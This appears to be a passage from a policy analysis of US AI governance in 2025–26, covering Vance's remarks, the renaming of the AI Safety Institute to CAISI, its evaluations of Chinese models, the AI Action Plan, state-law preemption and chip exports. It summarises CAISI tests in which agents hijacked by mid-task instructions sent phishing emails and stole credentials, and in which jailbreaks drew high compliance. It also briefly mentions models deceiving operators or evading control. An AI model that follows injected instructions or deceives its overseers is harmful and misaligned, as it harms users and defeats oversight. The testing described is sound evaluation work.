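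Vance's position was tested in September, when AI industry leaders publicly asked for a slowdown. Reporters questioned him about it on September 14, and IANS's *Vance questions AI firms' push for regulation* (2026) gives the fullest account of his answers. He said the risks were something "we're concerned by" and that he wanted to "regulate smartly", but he did not endorse a pause, and he brought up the race with China. He also said he felt "a little bit weird" about so many leading AI companies begging the government to regulate them, and that it felt like "a bit of a Trojan horse".

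Vance was repeating his Paris argument about incumbents 19 months later, in response to a much more serious claim, and it fits the new situation less well. Rules that burden small firms help large ones, but a slowdown would also cost the leading companies money and might let rivals catch up. They could still gain if the terms preserved their lead. Judging that would require looking at each company's proposal, and IANS notes that Vance neither named a company nor explained what he thought they would gain. Some of the alarm also came from people with no market position to protect. *JD Vance rejects calls to slow AI development* (Sunil, 2026) mentions Jacob Coxon, a researcher who had resigned from Anthropic and warned that AI could kill people by the end of the decade.

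Vance did not rule out a law. Asked who should lead on regulation, he said that Congress and the White House should ideally agree on it, so that it would last. Such agreement usually takes at least months, which would be a problem if the warning was right and time was short.

By September 16 he had become harsher toward the companies. Times of Oman's *Don't build 'Frankenstein' and then ask for government regulation* (2026) reports that he criticized AI developers for demanding global governance while continuing to build advanced systems. Andersen's *Bygger ni Frankenstein* (2026) reports that he said those building a Frankenstein should press the stop button themselves if the work became dangerous. At the same time, the UN secretary-general, António Guterres, was calling for stronger international cooperation on AI.

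This argument has some merit, because a company that sincerely believes its product may be catastrophic can stop making it without a law, and one that continues invites doubt about its sincerity. But if one company stops alone, a competitor may take over the work, which is why the companies wanted a rule for everyone. Vance had used the same reasoning in Rome, when he worried that the United States might pause and China might not, but he gave the companies no credit for it.

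On October 2, the Russian business daily Ведомости reported in *Вэнс сравнил попытки регулировать ИИ с мерами во время пандемии COVID-19* (2026) that Vance had compared the excitement over AI, and the attempts to regulate it, to the authorities' response to COVID-19. Three days earlier, Trump and six companies had signed the White House accord. The accord was voluntary, so Vance could support it and still distrust regulation. He could also make the comparison without thinking AI is harmless, since COVID was a real disease and critics of the response mostly objected to what governments did.

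## From AI Safety Institute to Center for AI Standards and Innovation

On June 3, 2025, four months after Vance's Paris speech, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick announced that he was turning the AI Safety Institute into the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). He kept it within the department's National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) and preserved most of its testing work, but he removed "safety" from its name and gave it new duties in the competition with China.

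### What the institute did

The institute could not compel a company to hand over a model, so it relied on voluntary agreements. Anthropic and OpenAI agreed to research and testing in August 2024, according to MeriTalk's *CAISI Enters Security Testing Agreements With Google, Microsoft, and xAI*. That autumn, the institute and its British counterpart tested an upgraded version of Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet before its release on October 22. According to NIST, the two institutes ran separate but complementary tests during a limited period of access. The tests covered four areas, including biology, cyberattacks, and "software and AI development", and the institutes gave Anthropic their findings before the release.

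The two institutes also evaluated OpenAI's o1 before its release on December 5. They published an overview (NIST's *Pre-Deployment Evaluation of OpenAI's o1 Model*) and a technical report (US AISI and UK AISI, 2024) so outsiders could examine the methods. The US institute also drafted voluntary guidance to help developers evaluate and reduce the risks of their models.

### Lutnick's announcement

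Lutnick presented the change as a defense of innovation against regulation. In the Department of Commerce's *Statement from U.S. Secretary of Commerce Howard Lutnick* (2025), he complained that "censorship and regulations have been used under the guise of national security" and promised that innovators "will no longer be limited by these standards". The complaint is odd because the institute had never been able to limit anyone. Its tests and guidance were voluntary, and the reporting requirement in Biden's order had ended in January.

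Lutnick also said the center would make sure commercial AI systems "remain secure to our national security standards", so he evidently wanted to keep some standards. The next day, Carvao (2025) called this language somewhat contradictory in a piece for the Harvard Kennedy School.

The department listed six tasks for the center. Here is how they compare with what the institute had been doing, partly under Biden's October 2024 memorandum:

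| Task | Institute under Biden | Center from June 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Voluntary tests of frontier models | At least two before release, within 180 days | Yes, with no number or deadline |
| Cyber, biological and chemical dangers | Yes | Yes |
| AI's ability to automate the development of dangerous models | Yes | No |
| Recommendations to a developer whose model could seriously harm the public | Yes | No |
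| Guidance for developers | On evaluating and reducing risks | On measuring and improving security |
| Abilities, flaws and spread of foreign AI | No | Yes |
| Opposition to foreign regulation of US technology | No | Yes |

A "no" for the center means only that the department left the task off its list, so CAISI could still do the work if its managers wanted to. The department told it to focus on "demonstrable risks, such as cybersecurity, biosecurity, and chemical weapons", and "such as" allows for others. Anthropic's tests with training code suggest that a model's skill at AI research is about as easy to demonstrate as its skill at hacking. But "demonstrable" seems meant to exclude more speculative worries, and an official who didn't want to study loss of control could cite it.

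Biden's 2023 order covered any large model, foreign or American, that might evade human control through deception. Lutnick's department told CAISI to look for vulnerabilities in American systems, but it mentioned backdoors and "covert, malicious behavior" only in connection with adversaries' AI. The department's text uses the word "safety" only in the institute's old name.

The center's duty to resist "burdensome and unnecessary regulation of American technologies by foreign governments" matches what Vance demanded in Paris. A testing body that has to defend American AI abroad has some reason to avoid finding fault with it at home, because foreign regulators could quote its findings.

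### Tests of Chinese models

Most of CAISI's later publications about particular models concerned Chinese ones. In his July 2025 action plan, Trump directed CAISI to evaluate them, and NIST published the first results on September 30 in *CAISI Evaluation of DeepSeek AI Models Finds Shortcomings and Risks*. CAISI compared three DeepSeek models with four American ones, three from OpenAI and one from Anthropic, on 19 benchmarks. Some benchmarks were public, and CAISI had built others with universities and other agencies.

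The best American model beat the best DeepSeek model on almost every benchmark and solved over 20% more software engineering and cyber tasks. The gap in security was wider. CAISI tried to hijack AI agents, software assistants that act on a user's behalf, by feeding them malicious instructions mid-task. Agents running on DeepSeek's most secure model were 12 times as likely to follow those instructions as agents running on the American frontier models. In a simulated environment, hijacked agents sent phishing emails and stole login details. Under a common "jailbreak", a trick for getting around a model's restrictions, the same DeepSeek model answered 94% of plainly malicious requests, compared with 8% for the American models.

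CAISI also found that DeepSeek's models repeated misleading Chinese Communist Party narratives four times as often as the American models did. Lutnick announced that "American AI dominates, with DeepSeek trailing far behind," and the performance and security scores supported his claim. But DeepSeek's models were still spreading, and CAISI reported that their downloads had risen by nearly 1,000% since January. In November, NIST's *CAISI Evaluation of Kimi K2 Thinking* rated Moonshot AI's model the best yet from China but still behind the leading American models.

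By the spring of 2026 the center had a way of expressing the gap in months. In NIST's *CAISI Evaluation of DeepSeek V4 Pro*, published on May 1, its staff borrowed a method from school testing called item response theory. They treated each model as a student and each task as an exam question. Every model *i* has an ability θᵢ and every task *j* has a difficulty δⱼ, and the chance that the model solves the task is

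pᵢⱼ = 1 / (1 + e^−(θᵢ − δⱼ)).

A model whose ability equals a task's difficulty has a 50% chance of solving it. A computer then finds the abilities and difficulties that best fit all the results, giving equal weight to each of five subjects: cyber, software engineering, natural sciences, abstract reasoning and mathematics.

CAISI converted the abilities to a scale on which every 400 points multiplies the odds of success by ten. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 scored 1,260 and DeepSeek V4 Pro scored 800, which gives GPT-5.5 about 14 times the odds of solving a given task. If DeepSeek's model has an even chance, GPT-5.5 should succeed about 93% of the time. DeepSeek V4 Pro performed about as well as GPT-5, which was then eight months old, so CAISI estimated that China lagged by about that long.

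DeepSeek's own figures suggested a lag of only two months. The two sets of results differ mainly because they include different tests. On contest mathematics, the Chinese and American models were almost level. On PortBench, a private CAISI test in which a model rewrites a program in another language, DeepSeek V4 Pro scored 44% and GPT-5.5 scored 78%. Developers can't easily train a model on tasks they have never seen, and CAISI chose its tests before it knew the results, so CAISI's estimate is probably better.

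CAISI also found that DeepSeek's model was now cheaper than the closest American equivalent on five of seven benchmarks. In 2025 it had found an American model that performed about as well as DeepSeek's best and cost 35% less to run. The new result was less welcome to Lutnick, and the center could evidently still publish findings that didn't flatter American companies.

Two more reports followed in July 2026. In its *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026), CAISI judged the new Chinese model to be about as capable overall as an American model from six months earlier, and only about four months behind in cyber skills. None of the publicly known hijacking attacks worked on it, a clear improvement on DeepSeek's record the year before. But the model never refused when CAISI asked it to build working software exploits.

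Later that month CAISI and the British institute tested another model, Kimi K3, on a simulated 32-step attack on a company network that would take a human expert about 20 hours. According to NIST's *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026), it reached step 17 on average, while the best American models reached step 28.5. Kimi K3 finished the attack in one of ten attempts, though the simulated network had no defenders.

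Vance objected to a pause because China might not stop. These estimates put the U.S. lead at some months, which suggests that a short pause would not immediately put China ahead. But CAISI compared mostly public models, and policymakers weighing a pause would also have to consider what companies in both countries had not yet released.

### Early access to American models

On May 5, 2026, the center announced agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI that let it test their models before and after public release. It had also renegotiated its 2024 agreements with Anthropic and OpenAI to fit Lutnick's instructions and the action plan. NIST's *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing* reports that the center had completed more than 40 evaluations by then, some of them on unreleased models.

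Developers often give CAISI versions of their models with the safeguards weakened or removed, because testers can't measure how much information a model could provide about a pathogen if its safeguards block the answers. The agreements also allow tests in classified settings, where specialists from other agencies can take part. NIST did not announce any power to delay a release. It expected the results to lead to "voluntary product improvements", much as the AI Safety Institute had expected in 2024.

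### Money, leaders and control

The center did all this on very little money. Congress gave it up to $10 million for fiscal 2026, according to Roll Call's *Federal AI security center measure advanced by House Science* (2026). The Associated Press estimated that this was about an eighth of the British counterpart's budget, in ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026). In 2025, Microsoft, Amazon, Meta and Google together invested $10 million in AI about every 15 minutes.

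On June 25, 2026, the House science committee unanimously approved a bill that would put the center into law and authorize $20 million a year for it from 2027 to 2032. The bill's Republican sponsor, Jay Obernolte, called even that "insufficient". He proposed authorizing $100 million a year and removing the bill's cap on how many technical experts the center could hire, but withdrew both amendments because nobody yet knew what the right numbers were.

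The center also kept losing directors. In April 2026 the administration removed Collin Burns, an AI researcher, four days after he took charge. Khanna (2026), a Democratic congressman, wrote to Lutnick that many people suspected the reason was the administration's hostility toward Burns's former employer, but the letter does not prove this. Chris Fall replaced Burns and resigned in July after three months. *Chris Fall Steps Down as CAISI Director* (Bennet, 2026) reported that Arvind Raman, the head of NIST, then became acting director. In November the center still had no permanent director.

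By then CAISI had also lost much of its independence. In June 2026 White House officials, including National Cyber Director Sean Cairncross, told it to stop publishing its evaluations, according to Gizmodo's *White House Defangs AI Testing Unit at the Worst Possible Time*, which relays a Wall Street Journal report. Some officials thought that Trump's executive order of June 2 had given a new group work that CAISI was already doing. Within weeks, Republican senator Ted Budd objected to the ban in a letter to Cairncross and Michael Kratsios, Trump's science and technology adviser, arguing that CAISI's research helps American developers (Budd, 2026).

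The ban was not complete, because the two July reports on Chinese models appeared after it. But CAISI's report on GLM-5.2 did not test for propaganda, a prominent part of the DeepSeek study. In August, Khanna asked Lutnick why the center had stopped publishing such findings. The Associated Press reported that by November the center had stopped publishing its research. The Information's *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework* reports that the administration was also withholding documents about its voluntary testing framework, despite a September agreement with the Protect Democracy Project, a nonprofit that had sued for information.

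In October the administration planned to move three of the center's senior officials to the White House, where they would report to Kratsios and Cairncross. A White House official blamed poor coordination with the Commerce Department, according to Reuters' *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House* (2026), which cited The Information. The following month two former government officials told the Associated Press that the White House had asked the center's staff to report to it informally. Critics feared that officials might alter or mute findings to please the technology industry. Others thought being closer to the president could bring the center more influence and money.

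The center had also changed its name again. In September, Trump had ordered agencies to say "super intelligence" instead of "AI" (Giella, 2026, *Trump's superintelligence rebrand causes confusion among federal agencies*). The center became the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence.

### Could the center check a warning of self-accelerating AI?

To judge such a warning independently, the government would need to know how much of AI researchers' work AI can already do. The clearest public sign that its testers have examined this is the "software and AI development" part of the 2024 test of Claude 3.5 Sonnet, a model now far out of date. None of the five subjects in the DeepSeek V4 Pro study is AI research. PortBench comes closest, since AI researchers write a lot of software, but a model could translate programs very well and still choose experiments poorly. CAISI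 may have examined this further in unpublished tests of American models.

Even a good test of the model wouldn't fully show how much AI speeds up a company's research, because that also depends on how its staff use the model and how much computing power they have for trying out ideas. The government would need the company's internal records to find out, and CAISI can ask for those but can't demand them. A test shortly before release could also miss the period when the acceleration began, because a company can use a new model in its own research for months before releasing it.

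### A loss of interest, or a safer label?

Carvao argued in July 2025 that the new name was "a mark of a deeper change in national priorities", away from long-term risk and public accountability and toward speed and competitiveness. MacKenzie, in *Commerce Transforms Center for AI Standards and Innovation*, saw the institute's core mission continuing under a new name, with bipartisan support. Nextgov's *Commerce rebrands its AI Safety Institute* (2025) took a middle view, reporting that the center would pay more attention to AI's commercial potential while still testing for safety.

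Carvao explains the announcement better. Lutnick attacked the use of national security to justify regulation, and his department left out the task most relevant to self-accelerating AI. But MacKenzie's view fits the center's first year better. The administration could have closed the institute, and a body with "safety" in its name was an easy target after Vance's speech. Instead, the center kept testing, and the number of companies with agreements grew from two to five. Lutnick may not have meant to protect it, but the people who wanted a working test body still had one in May 2026.

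Later events are harder to fit to either view. Officials took over the center's leadership and controlled what it published just as the White House was becoming more worried about frontier models and wanted the test results for itself. They would have had little reason to do this if they had simply lost interest in dangerous AI, and the center's new name didn't protect it. Anyone who relied on Lutnick's June 2025 statement would have underestimated how much testing the administration would want a year later, and would have had no reason to expect that it would want the results kept private.

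## The AI Action Plan of July 2025

On July 23, 2025, seven weeks after Lutnick renamed the AI Safety Institute, Trump released the action plan he had told his advisers in January to write. The main title of the White House's *America's AI Action Plan* (2025) is "Winning the Race." Three officials signed the introduction: Michael Kratsios, Trump's science and technology adviser; David Sacks, a venture capitalist and then special adviser for AI and cryptocurrency; and Marco Rubio, the secretary of state and acting national security adviser. The plan defines "dominance" and explains how the country would achieve it, at least in outline, which Trump had not done in January.

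### What winning meant

Kratsios, Sacks and Rubio wrote that whoever had "the largest AI ecosystem" would set global standards for AI and gain broad economic and military benefits. An ecosystem here includes chips, data centers, models, applications and their users, at home and abroad. In a more sweeping statement at the front of the plan, Trump called it a national security imperative to "achieve and maintain unquestioned and unchallenged global technological dominance".

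The three officials compared this contest to the space race, which had an obvious finish in the Moon landing. They named no event that would end the AI race, and a country that has to maintain its lead can always lose it. A government that thinks this way never reaches a point where it has won and is free to be careful.

Their definition still leaves more room for a slowdown than the slogans suggest. They thought that slow adoption by large organizations, especially in fields such as health care, was holding back AI's benefits more than any shortage of models. If they were right, delaying the next frontier model by a few months would cost the economy little, because many employers had not caught up with the existing ones. American companies could keep selling chips and software abroad in the meantime. But the three also wrote that America "must have the most powerful AI systems in the world",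 and a long pause would put that at risk. They did not discuss which goal should take priority.

### The three parts

The White House's *White House Unveils America's AI Action Plan* (2025) counted over 90 policy actions and promised them "in the coming weeks and months". None of them was binding in itself. The law firm McDermott Will & Schulte, in *White House releases 'America's AI Action Plan'* (2025), described the document as a set of nonbinding policy goals. It has no budget and no deadlines. Some of the main actions were:

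| Part | Action | Who leads | Legal force |
|---|---|---|---|
| Innovation | Find and repeal federal rules that hinder AI | White House science and budget offices | Agencies can drop guidance quickly, but repealing a regulation usually takes public notice and comment |
| Innovation | Consider a state's AI laws when awarding discretionary grants | White House budget office | Only as far as each grant law allows |
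| Infrastructure | Exempt routine data center work from full environmental review | Permitting agencies | Binding once an agency adopts the exemption |
| Infrastructure | Offer federal land for data centers and their power plants | Agencies with large landholdings | Existing land law |
| Infrastructure | Write security standards for data centers that hostile states might attack | Pentagon, intelligence agencies, NIST | Technical standards, with no penalties |
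| Diplomacy and security | Put together packages of American chips, models and software for export | Commerce | Voluntary for companies |
| Diplomacy and security | Control exports of parts for chipmaking machines | Commerce | Binding on exporters once Commerce issues rules |
| Diplomacy and security | Test frontier models for national security risks | CAISI | Voluntary for developers |

AI developers stood to gain permits, land and customers from this list, and they acquired almost no new duties.

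On the same day, Trump signed three executive orders that turned parts of the plan into instructions. AI Law Wiki's *America's AI Action Plan* lists them as orders 14318, on permits for data centers; 14319, on "woke AI" in government purchasing; and 14320, on exports. The purchasing order covers only what agencies buy, but developers that want federal customers have to heed it. The export order called for an American AI Exports Program, according to HSToday's *Trump Signs Trio of AI-Focused Executive Orders*.

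Trump signed orders that day on construction, exports and political bias. He signed none on understanding AI systems or testing frontier models, which the plan also recommends, and did not order security reviews of frontier models until June 2026. His choice of which recommendations to turn into orders is a better guide to his priorities in July 2025 than the full list of 90.

### Trump's speech

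Trump presented the plan at a Washington summit hosted by the Hill & Valley Forum and the All-In podcast, which Sacks co-hosts. CIO Dive quoted his promise that the United States would "do whatever it takes to lead the world in artificial intelligence".

He also talked about danger more directly than his advisers had in the plan. According to the transcript in Speak's *Winning the AI Race Part 5*, he said that AI had the potential "for peril as well as for progress", but that its daunting power was "not going to be a reason for retreat from this new frontier". He argued that this was all the more reason to make sure AI was "pioneered first and best". Later, discussing exports, he called forfeiting the race "the greatest threat of all".

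This strongly supports taking the dominance posture at face value. Vance had mostly avoided the subject of danger in Paris, but Trump acknowledged it and concluded that the country should hurry. But he was addressing technology executives, faced no particular danger at the time and gave up nothing by saying it. He also wanted some rules, as long as they were "more brilliant than even the technology itself". Spokane Public Radio (2025) quoted his description of the industry as "a beautiful baby" that the country had to help grow.

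Trump's offhand remarks can become policy, at least when the policy is as easy to carry out as a name change. In an aside, he said that he disliked the word "artificial" and that the name should change, adding, "I actually mean that." Fourteen months later he ordered agencies to say "super intelligence" instead.

### Where the plan deals with danger

Kratsios, Sacks and Rubio admitted that "the inner workings of frontier AI systems are poorly understood". Engineers often can't explain why a model gave a particular answer, so it is hard to predict what the model will do next or to rely on it where lives are at stake. The three officials recommended that DARPA, the Pentagon's advanced research agency, run a program on this problem with CAISI and the National Science Foundation.

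The program was to cover interpretability, control and robustness. Interpretability is the study of what happens inside a model. Robustness is a model's resistance to inputs that an attacker designs to make it fail. The officials didn't define control, but safety researchers use the word for methods that keep a model within limits even if it tries to get around them.

The officials said they wanted the government to be able to use AI systems "to their fullest potential" in high-stakes national security work, so the research was meant to speed up adoption. Whatever the motive, a method that can detect a model deceiving its operators would help the Pentagon decide whether to use the model, and would help any official trying to judge a warning. The White House had also conceded in writing that nobody fully understands these systems, which could help someone who wanted to slow AI down.

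The AI Action Plan said that the most powerful AI systems might pose new national security risks "in the near future", including cyberattacks and help with biological, chemical or nuclear weapons. It called for CAISI to evaluate frontier models together with their developers. Because American models were ahead, the plan said, the dangers in them were likely to be "a preview" of what adversaries would soon have.

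CAISI's 2026 estimates of China's lag imply that preview would last roughly four to eight months. With self-accelerating AI, the same reasoning could support opposite policies. Officials could spend those months on defenses and safety tests, or decide the lead was too short to waste any of it.

The plan's strictest safety measure concerns biology. Kratsios, Sacks and Rubio wanted to require every institution with federal research funding to buy synthetic DNA and RNA only from suppliers that screen both the sequences and the customers. They asked for enforcement "rather than relying on voluntary attestation". They therefore accepted compulsory safety rules, at least when the danger was concrete and the burden fell on laboratories and DNA suppliers instead of AI developers.

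The AI Action Plan also recommended that the Pentagon sign agreements with cloud companies for priority access to computing power in a national emergency. The agreements were meant for a major war, but they could take computing power away from commercial AI research in a crisis. This is the closest the plan comes to a means of slowing AI companies down.

### What the plan leaves out

The plan does not mention AGI, superintelligence or recursive self-improvement, and it sets no condition for slowing AI development. It uses the word "slow" only in complaints about AI adoption, government paperwork and regulations on chip factories. A week after the release, Insurance Journal's *'AI Action Plan' Does Not Address AGI, Superintelligence, or Alternate Intelligence* (2025) argued that these systems would make it even harder to see how AI reaches its answers, and that understanding this was urgent.

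Two passages in the AI Action Plan come close to discussing self-accelerating AI. The first says that general-purpose models "show promise in formulating hypotheses and designing experiments" and calls for automated laboratories in fields from chemistry to neuroscience. It does not list AI research, though AI research needs no laboratory and is easier to automate than chemistry. The second says that future breakthroughs may transform what AI can do and that the United States must remain the leading pioneer of them. An AI that could design its successors would be such a breakthrough, but the passage does not suggest that the government should treat it differently from any other.

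Trump's advisers could have kept Biden's request to test whether models could automate AI development without adopting the rest of his policy. The plan was meant for "near-term execution", so they might have left this danger out because they thought it was distant. The plan did not commit officials to any particular response if the danger arrived sooner, so officials would have to improvise.

### What Sacks and Kratsios believed

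On August 9, 2025, 17 days after the plan came out, Sacks wrote on X, "The Doomer narratives were wrong." He meant predictions that the leading AI model would improve itself, leave the others behind and quickly become a superintelligence. The economics blog Marginal Revolution reprinted the post with approval in *David Sacks is correct* (2025).

He argued that the opposite was happening. The best models scored similarly on performance tests, and companies kept overtaking one another, which he thought "shouldn't be possible" in a rapid takeoff. Models were also specializing in different areas, such as coding or mathematics. People still had to give them goals, supply context and check their work. He concluded that predictions of apocalyptic job losses were "as overhyped as AGI itself".

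Sacks had good evidence against one company's model suddenly pulling away from the rest, but his test can't detect several companies accelerating together. If AI sped up research equally at the five leading American companies he counted, their models would stay close together and keep overtaking one another while overall progress got faster. AI also doesn't have to choose its own goals to speed up research. In Anthropic's test with training code, people set the goal, and the models' results still improved enormously.

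Axios' *David Sacks' "Goldilocks" scenario* (2025) quotes Sacks's caveat that the AI race was "highly dynamic so this could change".

How much this belief matters to a forecast depends on how the official reasons. Let *p* be the chance that runaway self-improvement is near, *L* the harm that a slowdown would prevent if it is, and *C* the cost of slowing down, including any lost lead over China. Slowing down is worthwhile if

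*pL* > *C*.

In August 2025, Sacks thought *p* was so low that he hardly needed to consider the other two. A convincing warning would raise *p*, and someone who had rejected a slowdown only because the danger looked remote should then be willing to reconsider. Trump's speech suggests different reasoning. He granted that AI was dangerous and took this as a reason to win the race. On that view, evidence that AI is about to become far more powerful also raises *C*, because losing the race would be worse, so a warning might leave the decision unchanged or even favor speeding up.

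Sacks also opposed a slowdown for reasons that new evidence about *p* would not have changed. He thought the most likely bad outcome was a "marriage of corporate and state power" that used safety as a pretext for censorship. A company with a runaway lead would have alarmed him, but so would a government with the power to license AI, so he might have preferred to help the company's competitors catch up.

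Sacks also distrusted the people most likely to give a warning. In November 2025, Fortune (2025) reported his claim that public distrust of AI came from a $1 billion "Doomer Industrial Complex" financed by billionaires. In August 2026, two months after Anthropic warned about recursive self-improvement, he accused its chief executive, Dario Amodei, of wanting a "DMV for AI", according to a Fortune headline. The DMV is the state office that licenses drivers.

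Sacks, however, was no longer the president's AI adviser. Reuters reported on March 26, 2026 that he was leaving the post to become co-chair of the President's Council of Advisors on Science and Technology, which can only make recommendations. *White House Announces PCAST Members* (Taylor, 2026) reports that almost all of the council's first 13 members were current or former heads of big technology companies. A forecast based on Sacks's opinions would have relied on an adviser who left the job before the warnings came.

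Kratsios stayed. In New Delhi, he objected to global governance over the question of who should control AI, and that objection doesn't depend on how soon AGI arrives. It is a reason to expect him to oppose an international slowdown, but it is little help in predicting what he would do if evidence of danger at an American company convinced him.

### Reception and results

Business groups and technology companies welcomed the plan. In a collection of endorsements held by the American Presidency Project, the Business Roundtable praised the plan's approach to infrastructure and permits, and Aaron Levie, the head of the software company Box, called it "quite strong" and liked its clear mission to win. Their support was predictable, since these companies stood to benefit from faster construction and wider use of AI.

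Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI) campaigns for safeguards on AI, so its reaction is more informative. ARI praised the research on interpretability and control and saw much of the plan as part of a growing bipartisan consensus. Its warnings were about politics. It expected the threat to state funding to alienate Republicans who value state autonomy, and the demand for "objective" models to alienate Democrats worried about misinformation and bias. Goldman (2025) was more critical, writing in *Trump's AI agenda hands Silicon Valley the win* that the plan left ethics and safety behind.

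Both assessments fit the text, which has several safety measures and almost no obligations for AI companies. The administration's actions over the next ten months support Goldman's assessment, but its later actions are harder to classify. The three orders took effect at once. In November 2025, Trump launched the Genesis Mission, which adopted much of the plan's program for AI in science. CAISI tested both Chinese and American models, as the plan had called for.

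The plan directed agencies, including CAISI, to prioritize recruiting leading AI researchers, and it provided for CAISI to publish its findings about Chinese models "as appropriate". The administration later did nearly the opposite when it removed Collin Burns and told the center to stop publishing. Trump could speed up permits with his signature and the cooperation of agencies, but the plan didn't supply what was needed to test frontier models, which was money from Congress and staff who could have earned far more in industry.

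### The campaign against state AI laws

The plan's main domestic follow-up was a campaign for preemption, federal action that overrides or blocks state laws. The plan itself was fairly mild on this. It recommended that agencies consider a state's AI laws when awarding grants, but said Washington should "not interfere with states' rights to pass prudent laws". Three weeks before its release, the Senate had voted 99 to 1 to drop a proposed moratorium on state AI laws from Trump's tax bill. Trump went further than his advisers in his speech on the day the plan was released. He said a single state with very strict standards could hold up the whole industry, and asked for one federal standard that "supersedes all states".

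House Majority Leader Steve Scalise tried again in November, when he looked for a way to add preemption to the annual defense bill, which Congress had to pass. Axios' *Trump backs ban on state AI laws* (2025) reported that Trump supported him and wrote, "We MUST have one Federal Standard instead of a patchwork". Some Republicans objected. According to Fox News, Florida governor Ron DeSantis called preemption a "subsidy to Big Tech" that would stop states from protecting children and intellectual property. The final text of the defense bill, which negotiators released in early December, did not include preemption.

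Trump then acted alone. On December 11, 2025, he signed an order, published in the Federal Register as *Ensuring a National Policy Framework for Artificial Intelligence* (2025), that made it US policy to sustain AI dominance through a "minimally burdensome" national framework. A president can't cancel a state law by order, so he used the powers he had:

- Lawsuits. The attorney general had 30 days to set up an AI Litigation Task Force with no other job than challenging state AI laws. It could argue that a law unconstitutionally regulates commerce between states, conflicts with existing federal regulations or is unlawful for some other reason. A state law would stay in force unless a court agreed.
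- Money. The Commerce Department had 90 days to list "onerous" state laws. States on the list would lose access to some federal broadband money, as far as the law allowed, and agencies were to consider similar conditions for other grants.
- Federal rules. The Federal Communications Commission was to consider a national reporting and disclosure standard for AI models that would override conflicting state laws. The Federal Trade Commission was to explain when its ban on deceptive practices overrides state laws that require changes to a model's truthful output.
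- Legislation. Trump told Sacks and Kratsios to draft a recommendation to Congress for a single national framework. It could not propose overriding state laws on child safety, most rules for data centers, or a state's own use of AI.

The proposed disclosure standard is surprising, since Trump had ended Biden's federal reporting duty in January. It shows he could accept some federal reporting if it replaced stricter state rules. Trump also told the Commerce Department to identify state laws that forced developers to report information in ways that might violate the First Amendment. A law California had passed that September requires the largest AI developers to publish their safety plans and report serious safety incidents. With no federal duty to report, state laws like this one were among the few ways any American government could require a company to disclose a danger.

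Trump's order did not stop states from regulating AI. ABC News' *Trump tried to block state AI regulations* (2026) reported in June that they were increasingly doing so, six months after he had warned them not to. By October there was a court fight over Colorado, according to Addicting Info's explainer *Who gets to regulate AI?*. Colorado's ban on "algorithmic discrimination" was the only state law that Trump singled out in the order.

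Congress did not enact the framework that Trump wanted either. The most ambitious attempt was the Great American AI Act, a 269-page draft that Republican Jay Obernolte and Democrat Lori Trahan released on June 4, 2026. It would have frozen state laws on AI development for three years. According to Tech Times' *Federal AI Regulation Bill Freezes State Consumer Protections for Three Years* (2026), it would have required twice-yearly audits of OpenAI, Anthropic, xAI and Google DeepMind. It would also have written existing federal AI programs into law, according to Kelley's *Lawmakers propose AI framework that would preempt state laws for 3 years* (2026).

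House Democrats rejected the draft within hours, and labor unions and consumer advocates opposed it. A safety group quoted in Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026) thought it did too little about the dangers of advanced AI. Audits every six months would have been an advance on voluntary testing, but that is a long interval if AI is speeding up its own development. In late October, the country still had no comprehensive federal AI law. According to Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI* (2026), the Electronic Privacy Information Center, an advocacy group, was still arguing a month later that no president or agency could erase state AI laws, as it had since December 2025.

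Trump risked more politically on the preemption campaign than on the plan or the speech. He fought governors and legislators of his own party over it and kept going after Congress refused him, so he clearly wanted fewer rules for AI companies. The campaign is weaker evidence of how he would use federal power in an emergency, because a president could want to block state rules either to leave the industry alone or to make the decisions about AI himself. If it had succeeded, states could have done little to slow AI after a warning, leaving the decision almost entirely to the federal government.

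## Chip sales to China

The action plan defined winning both as having the most powerful AI systems and as having the largest AI ecosystem. Chip sales to China put these goals in conflict. Every advanced chip an American company sells there increases the company's share of the world market, but also the computing power of the main US rival. Trump had to sacrifice some of one goal for the other, so his decisions are better evidence of what he meant by dominance than his speeches are.

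### What chips do in a race

Computing power limits how much AI a country can train and run. A company with twice as many chips can train the same model in about half the time or test about twice as many ideas. It also needs chips to run the finished model. If AI starts to do AI research, copies of a company's own model will do part of its research, and the number of copies it can run will depend on how many chips it has.

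Chips are also easier to withhold than ideas or talent. Researchers publish papers and change jobs, but Nvidia, an American company, designs the leading AI chips, and TSMC manufactures them in Taiwan. The United States began restricting their export to China in 2022. The Chinese developer DeepSeek has said its lack of advanced American-designed chips is its biggest challenge in competing with companies like OpenAI (Kapoor, 2025, *Trump says US will export Nvidia H200 chips to China*).

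### Two decisions in the spring of 2025

Trump at first tightened the rules for China. In April 2025 his administration restricted exports of the H20, a weaker chip that Nvidia sold in China, and of AMD's comparable MI308. Nellis and Freifeld report in *Nvidia faces $5.5 billion charge as US restricts chip sales to China* that the H20's high-speed connections had raised concerns about supercomputers. Fast connections let thousands of modest chips work together on one large job.

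On May 13 the administration loosened the rules for almost everyone else by announcing that it would rescind Biden's AI Diffusion Rule, which companies would have had to start complying with two days later. According to the law firm Steptoe's *Trump administration charts new path on AI export controls*, the rule would have required a license to send certain advanced chips anywhere in the world and imposed the first export controls on model weights. The administration argued that the rule would have stifled American innovation and damaged relations with other countries. The Commerce Department said it would not enforce the rule while working on a replacement.

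Together the two decisions made a coherent policy of selling chips widely but keeping them from China. But the administration reversed the H20 ban within the year, and in August it proposed taking 15% of the proceeds, according to Reuters' *US to allow Nvidia H200 chip shipments to China, Trump says* (2025).

### The H200 approval

On December 8, 2025, Trump announced that Nvidia could sell the much stronger H200 to approved customers in China. He wrote that he had told President Xi Jinping, who "responded positively", and that 25% would go to the United States. He excluded Nvidia's newer Blackwell chips and their planned successors, the Rubin generation. *Donald J. Trump Truth Social Post 04:29 PM EST 12/08/25* (TrumpDailyPosts, 2025) reprints a fuller text, in which Trump also complained that Biden had made companies spend billions on "degraded" products that nobody wanted.

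The 25% charge is an import tax. The chips go from Taiwan to the United States, where the government taxes and checks them, and then to China. They probably take this route because the Constitution forbids taxes on exports.

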